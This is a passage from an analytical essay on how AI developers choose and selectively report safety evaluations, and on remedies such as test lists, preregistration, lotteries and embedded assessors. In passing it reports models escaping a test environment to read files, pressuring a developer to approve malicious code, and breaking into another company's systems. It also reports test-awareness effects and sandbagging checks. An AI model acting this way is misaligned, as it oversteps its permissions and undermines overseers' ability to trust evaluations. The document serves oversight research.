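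Developers also describe the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench's creators call it a coding test, but only 53.7% of the announcements presented it as one. Some developers listed it under reasoning, and xAI first labelled it "Coding" and later "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

Baack and colleagues also argue that criticism of a benchmark has little effect on its popularity. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions it reviewed in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. More than 60% of that year's mentions of the benchmark came after the review. But the review appeared mid-year, so we would expect roughly that share if developers had carried on as before. The figure also doesn't show whether some of them dropped the benchmark.

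Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks to tell a story of progress. The researchers deliberately excluded model cards, so their figures cover how developers advertise capabilities, not how they report dangers. The study also can't separate the choice probability from the reporting probability, because when a benchmark is missing, the developer may have skipped the test or run it without publishing the score.

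Selection in advertising can also bias readers in the opposite direction from selection in a safety report. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the launch page for the next model, Anthropic says that the model designed three working electronic devices from scratch and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. If Anthropic picked these from among less successful projects, readers will overestimate what the model can do and may overestimate its dangers too. When a dangerous skill is also a selling point, such as finding security flaws in software, a developer has a commercial reason to publish a high score. It has much less reason to advertise that its model is good at deceiving people or designing viruses.

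### Details missing from safety reports

Developers also choose how to present the tests they report. Reed and colleagues assessed three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, against a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests. These reports were chosen because they were among the most detailed, so the results describe the better end of current practice. Two of the three researchers marked most of the evaluations independently, all three then settled disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object.

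At least one report fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria in the main comparison. For any single test, the reports did considerably worse. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test and 8 of the 22 that applied to another, while the Gemini report never met more than 5 of 19. The developers also left out different things. All three used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, but Google gave confidence intervals and no scores for human experts, while the other two did the reverse.

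Leaving out human experts' scores can change what a reader concludes. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models and found it somewhat better. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts on the same six tests. Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the experts took a harder version of the virology test. But a reader who sees that a model is about as good as experts will be more worried than one who sees only that it has improved. This kind of omission is relevant to the reporting probability.

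None of the three developers stated concretely what result would have overturned its conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a blog commentary on Anthropic's November 2026 card. In one biology exercise, 27 of 32 participants said they could not have completed their task within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic judged that the model had not reached its higher level of concern. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know how high the numbers would have had to be for Anthropic to conclude otherwise.

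A missing threshold affects the likelihood of a pass, but not the choice probability or the reporting probability, since the developer ran the test and published the result. If a developer can decide after seeing a score whether it counts as a pass, a dangerous model is more likely to pass than the test's design suggests. In the extreme case, the developer would call any score a pass, and the likelihood ratio is 1. Readers can partly protect themselves by ignoring the verdict and judging the score directly.

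### Gaps in almost every published result

The three reports that Reed and colleagues studied are a small and unusually good sample. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) instead collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, from 30 organisations that included both developers and outsiders. For each combination of model, benchmark and scoring method, they checked whether the record included the basic settings needed to repeat the test. At least one was missing in 96.5% of cases. The settings most often missing were the limit on answer length and the "temperature", which controls how random the answers are.

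Records of agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task over many steps, never included the evaluation plan or its limits. No benchmark record linked to a plan registered in advance. Without a plan, readers can't make the corrections that repeated testing may require.

Developers documented their tests less well than outsiders did. In 180 cases where a developer and an outside party both reported results for the same model on the same benchmark, the outsiders filled in 16.6% of the basic documentation fields on average, and the developers filled in none. Outsiders also left most of the fields blank, which suggests that poor documentation is largely a habit, though the developers' omissions could also be a sign of concealment.

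A gap that appears in nearly every record can't be strong evidence about any particular model. Suppose 20% of the results come from dangerous models, and all of those lack at least one setting. For 96.5% of all results to have a gap, about 95.6% of the results from harmless models must have one too. The likelihood ratio of a gap is then 1/0.956, or about 1.05, which is the highest it can be given that 20% share. The rare complete record could be much stronger evidence, because in this extreme case only harmless models would have one.

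### Accurate scores can still be selected

If outsiders repeat a developer's tests and get the same scores, that is some evidence that the developer is honest. *Evaluation Cards* found that 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks had a score from only one party. Among the rest, 7.2% had scores that differed by more than the paper's threshold of 5%, so most reports seemed to agree. But scores differed by more than the threshold in 94 (51.9%) of 181 groups in which several organisations had reported on the same metric. The two rates of disagreement probably differ so much because many of the pairs had no directly comparable scores.

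Even the second figure doesn't mean that developers misreport their results, because Reuel and colleagues applied the same threshold to every benchmark and did not account for random variation, and organisations often test the same model with different settings. Independent reporting was more common for safety benchmarks than for agentic or general ones. That is mildly reassuring, although public collections of results probably include few private tests of dangerous capabilities, such as Anthropic's DNA test.

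If an auditor repeats every published test and always gets the same result, this shows only that the published scores were accurate. In the earlier example, every developer ran both tests but published a pass on B only if its model had failed A. The auditor would find no mistakes in any report, yet 74% of the models with a report of only "passed B" are dangerous. To discover this, the auditor would have to look at the tests that the developers didn't report.

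Google DeepMind makes a broader promise on its website, saying that its safety reports contain "the full results from our evaluations". If this covers every evaluation the company ran on a model, the reporting probability is 1 and readers don't need to adjust any result for selective publication. But it could mean only that the company gives full results for the evaluations it chose to include. The company could remove the ambiguity by stating how many evaluations it ran in total.

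### Late and missing reports

Sometimes people start using a model before its developer has published a report. On April 2, 2025, Google DeepMind told Fortune (2025) that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it and that a report was coming, but by April 9 it had published no model card. Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on April 16. In it, Google promised a detailed technical report after the model family became generally available and separate reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences". The report that Reed and colleagues examined is dated June 27.

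Google said it had already run its tests, so the delay concerns the reporting probability. A fixed publication schedule for every model would be an innocent explanation, because it wouldn't depend on any one model's results. But readers in early April had only a promise to rely on. In hindsight, the comparison with human experts shows that they would have been right to allow for worrying biology scores, but it doesn't show that the scores caused the delay.

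That same spring, OpenAI gave a different kind of reason for publishing no technical safety report for GPT-4.1. According to Fortune, it said the model was "not a frontier model". If OpenAI skips reports only for models clearly weaker than ones it has already tested, a missing report is mildly reassuring. How reassuring depends on whether readers accept OpenAI's view of the model. Google could not have given this reason for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it described as its most advanced model for complex tasks.

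Some developers report no tests for certain dangers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what seven developers had reported by July 2025 about their leading models. It lists more than ten chemical and biological evaluations for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and none for DeepSeek's R1.

Such differences between developers are hard to interpret. If a company never reports biological tests, its silence can't help a reader distinguish its dangerous models from its harmless ones. But the silence may still help a reader compare that company's models with those of other companies, because a developer that doesn't test for biological dangers may also do less to prevent them. The company may also have tested its model and published nothing, so the table reflects both the probability that a developer chooses to run a test and the probability that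 it reports the result.

Mythos 5.1 came out without tests by AISI, the UK institute that had paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. According to Mowshowitz, the card for Mythos 5.2 in November has a section on AISI's tests. AISI had resumed most of its work by then, so the return of its tests is some evidence that the pause caused the earlier gap, though Anthropic might instead have gone back to AISI in response to criticism.

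### Changes from one report to the next

A developer's successive reports are easier to compare than reports from different companies, because budgets and habits differ less. Anthropic, for example, released major versions of its most capable model in June, September and November 2026. The table includes changes mentioned in earlier sections and some newer ones.

| Change | Reason given, or likely reason | What it bears on |
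|---|---|---|
| OpenAI retired two prompt-injection tests | Recent models scored near the maximum | Choice probability |
| OpenAI said it would stop publishing results for an old set of harmful requests | Recent models handled them almost perfectly | Reporting probability |
| OpenAI updated some alignment tests after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card | No specific reason in its note on the change | Choice probability, though readers can see the new results too |
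| Anthropic plans to drop its DNA test from future cards | It doubts that the test measures anything meaningful | Choice or reporting probability, depending on whether it still runs the test |
| Anthropic called a worrying result on influence campaigns inconclusive | The test seemed saturated and used simulated people | Neither, because it published the result |
| Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.2 would publish harmful software packages | Probably earlier incidents | Choice probability |

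Saturation is the most common explanation for dropping a benchmark, and it is plausible given how quickly developers replace them. Baack and colleagues found that 71.9% of the benchmarks in the 2025 announcements were no more than about three years old. Developers can drop a benchmark for reasons that have little to do with danger. Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated business, had a section in Anthropic's June 2026 card but not in the September card.

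Saturation can also affect how to interpret a bad result, as in Anthropic's test of influence campaigns. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range associated with the company's threshold for harmful manipulation. Saturation here means that models score high enough to cause concern. If nearly every recent model scores that high, whether or not it could manipulate real people, a high score is weak evidence of danger. A low score would be strong evidence of safety, so it can be reasonable to treat the two differently. But a reader should be more willing to accept the different treatment if the developer pointed out the problem before it knew the score.

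The November card adds a test concerning public package registries, where programmers download ready-made software. The September card has no section on it. Earlier in the year, Mythos 5 had pressed a real software developer to approve malicious code during an AISI evaluation, so Anthropic had good reason to look for related behaviour. That incident is public, and a reader who has already taken it into account should not become more suspicious just because Anthropic added a test.

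OpenAI kept the old results when it updated the GPT-6 Astra card. In a September 2026 changelog entry, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had added a note to the main text and put results from the new versions of the tests in an appendix. If it had replaced the old results without comment, readers could not have known that there had been two versions. Anthropic also keeps a changelog. Two days after publishing its June card, it corrected details such as the setting at which the model did best on Vending-Bench.

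Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers far more subjects than the company's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It has long sections on weapons, cybersecurity, manipulation and loss of control. It describes independent external testing in the first three areas, and its section on weapons discusses whether the model recognises tests or deliberately underperforms. The wider range is evidence that Google's practice has changed, but it also makes the two reports hard to compare. A danger that appears only in the later report may be new, or Google may not have looked for it before.

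### Bad news in the reports

Developers do publish unfavourable results. In its September card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Anthropic models, and that it was less honest under pressure. Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from "very low" to "low". An outside tester saw the model exploit a security flaw to read files outside its test environment, and Anthropic rated the incident low in severity but included it "for transparency". OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability under its own framework.

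These examples rule out the simplest form of selection, in which a developer publishes only passes. They don't show how many bad results went unpublished. A developer that publishes most of its bad results and one that publishes only a tenth of its own could produce similar-looking reports if the second ran more tests.

A developer may also publish a result without giving readers enough information to use it. For example, Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested seemed to affect a choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Cheema criticises the card for unclear wording and incomplete disclosure of these results. Anthropic is very unlikely to have wanted to hide the problem, since it published the lower figure for Mythos 5.1 as well.

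### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can reduce a developer's control over the choice of tests, but only if its own tests are hard enough. In June 2026, METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR could not use the tasks to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, and said it would need more hard tasks to do so.

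For Mythos 5.1 three months later, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic: the 212 benchmark scores, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It also ran a few of its own tests over ten business days. METR may have changed its approach partly because it had run out of hard tasks. If so, its choice of evidence depended on how capable the model was. This is awkward for readers, because the evaluator has to rely most on the developer when assessing the models that most need independent testing.

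The developer can also influence how outside tests are reported. METR drafted its summaries for the Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 cards, Anthropic could review and edit them, and METR approved the final text. METR discloses this arrangement and that Anthropic did not pay for the work. METR's approval makes a serious distortion unlikely, but readers can't tell what an unedited summary would have contained.

The summary for Mythos 5.2 appeared on November 9, but it reported observations METR had made by September 23 on an early snapshot of the model. METR had since completed a separate assessment of AI research at Anthropic, using much more internal information. The summary refers readers to that assessment but gives only METR's views from September.

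### Do developers' choices vary with danger?

Counting how often developers chose each test can't show whether they choose differently for dangerous and harmless models. In the earlier example where worried engineers picked test B, 400 of the 1,000 models took it. If developers had used a biased coin that picked B 40% of the time, about 400 models would also have taken it. A survey of which tests developers ran would give about the same figures in both cases, but the probability that a model that passes B is dangerous is 29.6% with the worried engineers and 13.6% with the coin.

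The surveys of announcements, published results, and chemical and biological reporting show that developers choose and report safety evaluations in different ways, but none of the surveys compares those choices with an independent measure of how dangerous the models were.

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) asked developers about their reasons for choosing what to run and publish. They also examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models and 183 later sources, most of them from outsiders, and scored how well each covered seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental costs. The developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined over time for bias and environmental impact. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and differences in performance between groups more broadly and rigorously, but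 only the developers could report authoritatively on matters such as the origin of their training data.

In interviews, developers indicated that they often gave these disclosures low priority unless disclosing helped sell the product or satisfied a regulation. This suggests that many gaps have nothing to do with bad results, which would bring the ratio of the reporting probabilities closer to 1. But a developer that had hidden a bad result would be unlikely to tell an interviewer. The study also did not cover biological weapons or similar dangers, and companies may make those decisions differently because the consequences are more serious.

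Some developers have said openly that they test or report less when they expect less danger. OpenAI gave this reason for the missing report for GPT-4.1, and Anthropic gave it for leaving out uplift trials for some models that did not advance the frontier. If these explanations are true, the ratio of the choice probabilities for a missing evaluation is below 1. No comparable evidence shows developers avoiding tests because they expect a model to fail. Such avoidance would be much harder to document, however, because companies have no reason to announce it, while they have good reason to announce that they do less when they expect less danger.

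A direct study would not need many models. Suppose researchers knew that 20 models were dangerous and 20 were harmless. If developers ran test B on 80% of dangerous models and 30% of harmless ones, as in the example with worried engineers, the researchers would expect to find that it had been run on 16 of the dangerous models and 6 of the harmless ones. If the true probabilities were equal, chance would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in 200 such studies. The difficulty is finding out which models are dangerous. Somebody other than the developers would have to give all 40 models the same strong tests, including models whose developers thought testing was unnecessary. To study the reporting probability, the researchers would also need a complete list of the tests each developer had run, with the results.

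## Ways to make the choice less informative

The public has no such lists, so readers can't measure how much developers' choices depend on danger. Developers, outside testers and governments can make the question matter less by limiting what a developer gets to choose. The table shows how much each arrangement limits the developer's control over the three choices.

| Arrangement | Which tests to run | When to stop or repeat | What to publish |
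|---|---|---|---|
| List of every test run | No | Yes, if it counts every attempt | Yes |
| Plan registered in advance | Partly | Yes, if the plan sets the number of attempts | Yes, if readers compare the report with the plan |
| Reporting standard | No | Partly | Partly |
| Tests set by an outsider | Yes | Yes, if the outsider publishes every attempt | Yes |
| Lottery | Yes | No | No |
| Assessors inside the company | Partly | Partly | Yes, if they control their own reports |

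### A list of every test

The simplest of these is for the developer to list every evaluation it ran, including those whose results it doesn't publish. In the earlier example where half of all developers run test A and hide any failures, a report of only "passed B" leaves the probability of danger at 22.2%. With a list, that probability would be 13.6% if the developer never ran A and 74% if the list included A without a result.

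Kasy and Spiess (2022), in *Optimal Pre-Analysis Plans*, study a general version of this problem, in which an analyst wants a favourable decision and can omit results but can't falsify them. Omitting results works only because the decision-maker doesn't know which results exist. Otherwise, the decision-maker could demand all of them and threaten the worst possible decision if any were missing. Kasy and Spiess also show that a workable decision rule must never leave the analyst worse off for reporting more. The list meets this condition in the example, since also publishing the failure on A would leave the estimate at 74%.

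Producing a list need not take much work. Anthropic had already collected scores on 212 benchmarks when METR assessed Mythos 5.1. Deciding what counts as a test is harder. An engineer who spends an afternoon asking the model dangerous questions learns something about it, but the company may not call that an evaluation. A developer could also run A on a slightly different version of the model and leave it off the list because the released version never took it. The list therefore has to cover earlier snapshots and repeated attempts. Even a complete list doesn't affect which tests a developer chooses, because a worried developer can run only B and list it honestly.

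### Plans registered in advance

A developer can also commit to an evaluation plan before it has any results. Researchers in medicine and psychology often do this through preregistration, filing a dated plan of what they will measure and how they will analyse it. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a similar protocol for AI evaluations. They complain that recent system cards from some of the largest developers contain very little information about why the developers chose their benchmarks or whether they tested the model on others. Under the protocol, evaluators set goals, justify their methods and file the plan in a time-stamped repository before collecting the main data. According to the project's summary, *PREP-Eval v1.0*, evaluators finish with a report that explains every departure from the plan.

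Kasy and Spiess calculate how much a plan can help. One of their examples has ten possible studies of the same effect, and the analyst has managed to run each with a probability between 50% and 90%. A reader who takes the reported studies at face value, using a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, will wrongly conclude that there is an effect almost half the time. A reader who accepts only complete sets of ten avoids this problem but will miss most real effects. In the best solution, the analyst announces in advance which studies are available, and the reader concludes that there is an effect only if all of them appear in the report and together support it. The false-alarm rate is then exactly 5%, and the reader detects far more real effects than without a plan.

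For a safety test, the equivalent of a false alarm in this example is a dangerous model that passes. A regulator could accept only registered tests that at most 10% of dangerous models pass. Only test A qualifies. In the basic example, A's rate stays at 10% whatever the developer suspected when it registered the test, so the plan protects a regulator who relies on error rates. It gives less protection to a reader who wants the probability that this particular model is dangerous. If engineers used the model for weeks and then registered B because they were worried, a pass on B still leaves that probability at 29.6%.

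Kasy and Spiess also assume that the analyst's private knowledge doesn't help predict the results once the truth is known. A developer violates this assumption if it registers a chemistry test for a model it knows is strong in biology, as in the earlier example.

A time stamp shows when the developer filed the plan, but not what it had already tried. The developer could run both tests privately and then register the one the model passed. It could also file several plans and mention only one, unless the registry is public. Registering before the end of training would make private tests less useful, but the developer would have to plan tests for a model whose abilities it doesn't yet know.

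Plans also go out of date. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025) points out that researchers usually can't foresee every contingency and plan the best response to each. In one case it mentions, researchers registered ten additional plans, totalling 368 pages, to study new outcomes after collecting more data. When the data show that the registered analysis was a poor choice, researchers can still report it and add a better one. Carro and colleagues likewise let evaluators revise a plan if they document the changes.

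A plan that is too rigid could let more dangerous models pass. In the earlier comparison of policies, 40 of the 200 dangerous models passed when worried developers picked the strict test, A, compared with 70 when a coin flip chose the test. A plan that stopped worried developers from using A would lose this advantage. It seems better to treat the plan as a minimum. If every developer had to run B and worried ones also ran A, about 34 dangerous models would pass every test they took, assuming that the two results are independent once we know whether a model is dangerous. The decision to add A would still be evidence, but readers would see it in the report along with the result.

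### Reporting standards

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for what developers should say about the chemical and biological benchmark results they publish. Under this standard, developers should state the exact version of the model they tested, how many times they ran the test, and what result, if any, would rule a dangerous capability in or out. They should also state what evidence would overturn their conclusion and whether they registered this in advance.

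Some of these details help with the problem of stopping. If a report gives the number of runs, readers can allow for repeated attempts, and a registered threshold prevents the developer from deciding afterwards that a bad score was a pass. But the standard covers how well developers report their tests, not how good the tests are. Its summary checklist has no question about what other tests the developer ran, so a developer could run tests A and B, publish only B, and still answer every question about B.

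Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) recommend that evaluation reports include more information about the testers, such as who selected and paid them and what access they had. Readers need this information to judge whether a tester had a reason to avoid a difficult test. Their paper, *Audit Cards*, scores 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, giving 0 for omitting a subject and 2 for covering it comprehensively. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluation covered, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for integrity, which includes how the testers were chosen and paid. But a high score doesn't mean the testing was good, because a report could get full marks on review by stating that nobody had reviewed the work and explaining why.

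When details of a weapons test are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that party in the report. In the earlier example, a security review blocked half of the results on test A. If a third party confirmed that the review had blocked the result on A, the probability of danger after a report of only "passed B" would fall from 22.2% to 13.6%.

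### Tests set by an outsider

If somebody else runs the same tests on every model, the developer no longer chooses the tests or decides which results get published. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful capabilities, comes close to this with its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It writes its own benchmarks, runs them on new releases and publishes every result. In early December 2026, the tracker had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models.

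Gray Swan's coverage was uneven. It had tested 54 models' safeguards against helping with chemical weapons, but had measured how often models cheat when acting as agents for only 20. It listed 16 results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 9 for GPT-6.2 Sol, although both reports carried the same date. Readers might wonder why Gray Swan didn't run a particular test on a particular model, just as they do with a developer's own report. But the gaps are probably less informative, because Gray Swan knows less about a new model than its developer does and has less to gain if the model passes.

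The weapons benchmarks measure how often an attacker gets past a model's safeguards in a single attempt. A low figure is a good sign about the safeguards but weak evidence of what the model could do without them. Finding out whether the model has a dangerous capability requires a different test.

Developers can also train a model for a test more easily if they know it is coming. Suppose every model must take test A, and developers adjust their training until dangerous models pass it 60% of the time instead of 10%. Test A is then no better than test B. The probability that a model is dangerous after it passes is 13.6%, but a reader who relies on A's original error rates will put it at 2.6%. This reader is right to ignore the choice of test, since developers had no choice, but is using the wrong likelihood.

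Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that they don't end up in training data. This makes it harder to train for the test, but a developer that runs a model on its own servers could in principle record the questions.

### Hidden questions in a simulated market

Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) used a simulation in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* to explore the effects hidden questions might have. Six simulated developers compete for customers over 40 rounds, while investors, a regulator and the media react to events such as new scores and safety incidents. The developers, investors and regulator follow fixed rules in some runs, and language models make their decisions in others. Customers' satisfaction depends on what a model can actually do, so a benchmark is misleading if its scores differ from the satisfaction of the customers it is most relevant to.

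Dave and colleagues compared runs with all 13 benchmarks public to runs with all of them hidden. When language models made the decisions, hiding the benchmarks narrowed the gap between scores and satisfaction on ten benchmarks and widened it on the three covering instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gap widened on those three because the hidden versions tested a slightly different mix of skills. The clinical benchmark, for example, mostly tested knowledge, but its hidden version gave more weight to general reasoning, which the developers had trained more heavily. Scores rose even though the models were no more useful to clinicians. When the hidden versions tested exactly the same mix of skills as the public ones, no benchmark's gap consistently widened.

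The researchers chose the mixes of skills themselves, and they offer the result as a hypothesis to test, not a prediction about real markets. In the runs with fixed rules, at least 93% of the change came from scoring the same abilities differently, and very little from developers changing what they trained. The simulation is therefore a useful warning that a hidden test may not measure what its name suggests, but it is weak evidence about whether hiding the questions stops developers from training for a test. It also leaves out the internal tests that developers use to decide whether a model is safe to release.

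A smaller experiment gave the evaluator a conflict of interest. Developers could pay for up to ten submissions in each round, with only the best one counting, and those that paid also learned more about new benchmarks. Dave and colleagues compared this with the ordinary market in two matched pairs of runs that used language models. The average gap between scores and satisfaction was wider under the conflict of interest, by 0.011 in one pair and 0.008 in the other. These results suggest the direction of the effect, but two pairs are too few to establish its size.

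They took the idea partly from a real case in which Meta privately tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, before releasing the model. Dave and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which testing 20 versions raised the expected best score by about 50 points. An outsider's test therefore doesn't solve the problem of repeated attempts unless the outsider limits each developer to one attempt or publishes the results of every attempt.

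### Choosing tests by lottery

A regulator or outside tester could provide the chance device that Birnbaum's principle requires. The developer would first hand over the final version of its model. Someone else would then draw the tests at random in public, and the developer would have to publish the results whatever they were. A reader who saw a pass on B could keep the 13.6% figure without adjusting it for the choice of test.

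A lottery also helps against a developer that knows what a test will miss, as the coin toss did in the chemistry and biology example. A larger pool of tests makes it harder to prepare a model for the ones it will face. Suppose the pool contains 20 tests, and the developer has trained its model to pass ten of them even if it is dangerous. If the developer could choose which four to run, it would choose from those ten. If a lottery draws the four, the chance that all of them come from those ten is 4.3%. That chance rises to 28% if the developer has prepared the model for 15 of the 20.

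The main drawback is that a lottery sometimes assigns a weak test when a better one was available. With a fair coin, 70 of the 200 dangerous models pass, compared with 20 if every model took test A. A lottery therefore makes most sense for choosing among tests of similar strength, or for allocating a strong test when laboratories can't run it on every model.

The draw also has to be final. Suppose that a developer, whenever it is worried, secretly redraws until it gets test B. A pass on B then leaves the probability of danger at 17.9%, as it did for the developer whose laboratory was busy half the time. A developer could also withdraw a model after an unwelcome draw and submit a slightly altered one. Publishing each draw as it happens would expose both tricks, but the organiser would still need separate rules against repeating a test or hiding the result.

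### Assessors inside the company

Most of these arrangements depend on someone being able to check what the developer did. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving outside assessors the same kind of access to systems, staff and documents as employees have. They could learn of tests that the developer ran but didn't publish, and ask why it never ran others. The proposal calls for detailed public reports at least once a quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information under narrow rules, but the assessors would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction affected their conclusions. By contrast, Anthropic could edit METR's summaries for the Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 cards.

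Early trials were small. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. That summer, METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They could not question the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

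The arrangement is becoming more permanent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, announced that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. A week later, Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questioned whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) supports such arrangements but warns that they may achieve little if assessors lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

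Developers can still influence what an assessor sees. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say in *Frontier AI Auditing* that when an assessment uses non-public information, the developer can substantially influence its timing, scope and publication. They want auditors to define their own criteria instead of just checking the approaches the developer has selected. Apollo Research's design, by contrast, centres on verifying or falsifying the developer's safety claims. This gives the assessor something definite to test, but a developer could avoid an awkward subject by making no claim about it.

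A company could also look for an auditor likely to give a favourable verdict. If it hired several and published only the most favourable report, readers would face the same problem as when a developer repeats test A until the model passes. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement to prevent this. They also warn that parts of an audit can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their systems, so auditors should state the conditions under which their findings remain valid.

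An assessor can limit a company's control over timing by examining several companies at once. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), an online summary of a METR report with the same name, METR's pilot assessment covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month, from mid-February to mid-March 2026. No company could wait for a more favorable month. But if participation is voluntary, readers still have to ask why other companies stayed out.

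### What the rules require

Rules in Europe and the United States address parts of this problem. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but Carro and colleagues note that developers who sign it must run state-of-the-art evaluations relevant to the risk. Charnock, Williams and colleagues quote a further requirement to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". But unless the developer must also publish everything these evaluators find, the requirement doesn't determine how likely a result is to be reported.

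California's SB 53 requires public summaries of risk assessments, but its reporting section names no tests. According to Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, developers must also assess the risks of using models inside the company and submit summaries every quarter. They list New York's RAISE Act among the laws that require private reports to regulators. In their view, neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what developers should disclose about internal use. A developer that complies with such rules can therefore still have a lot of freedom over which results to include.

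Illinois goes further on outside checks. Charnock, Williams and colleagues report that its SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law, and to publish a framework describing how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Such an audit can show that a developer broke the rules, but if the rules don't require a particular test, the auditor may have no grounds to object when the developer leaves it out.

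Companies have also made promises that go beyond these laws. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman then made a similar commitment. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A company can withdraw a voluntary promise just when an assessment is likely to go badly, and the withdrawal could itself be evidence about its models.

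Developers have some legitimate reasons to resist full disclosure. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues warn that details about internal models could reveal business plans to competitors or help attackers get around safeguards. They suggest that developers publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties. Regulators could then see bad results that the public can't, and the public would have to rely on regulators to object if a summary left those results out.
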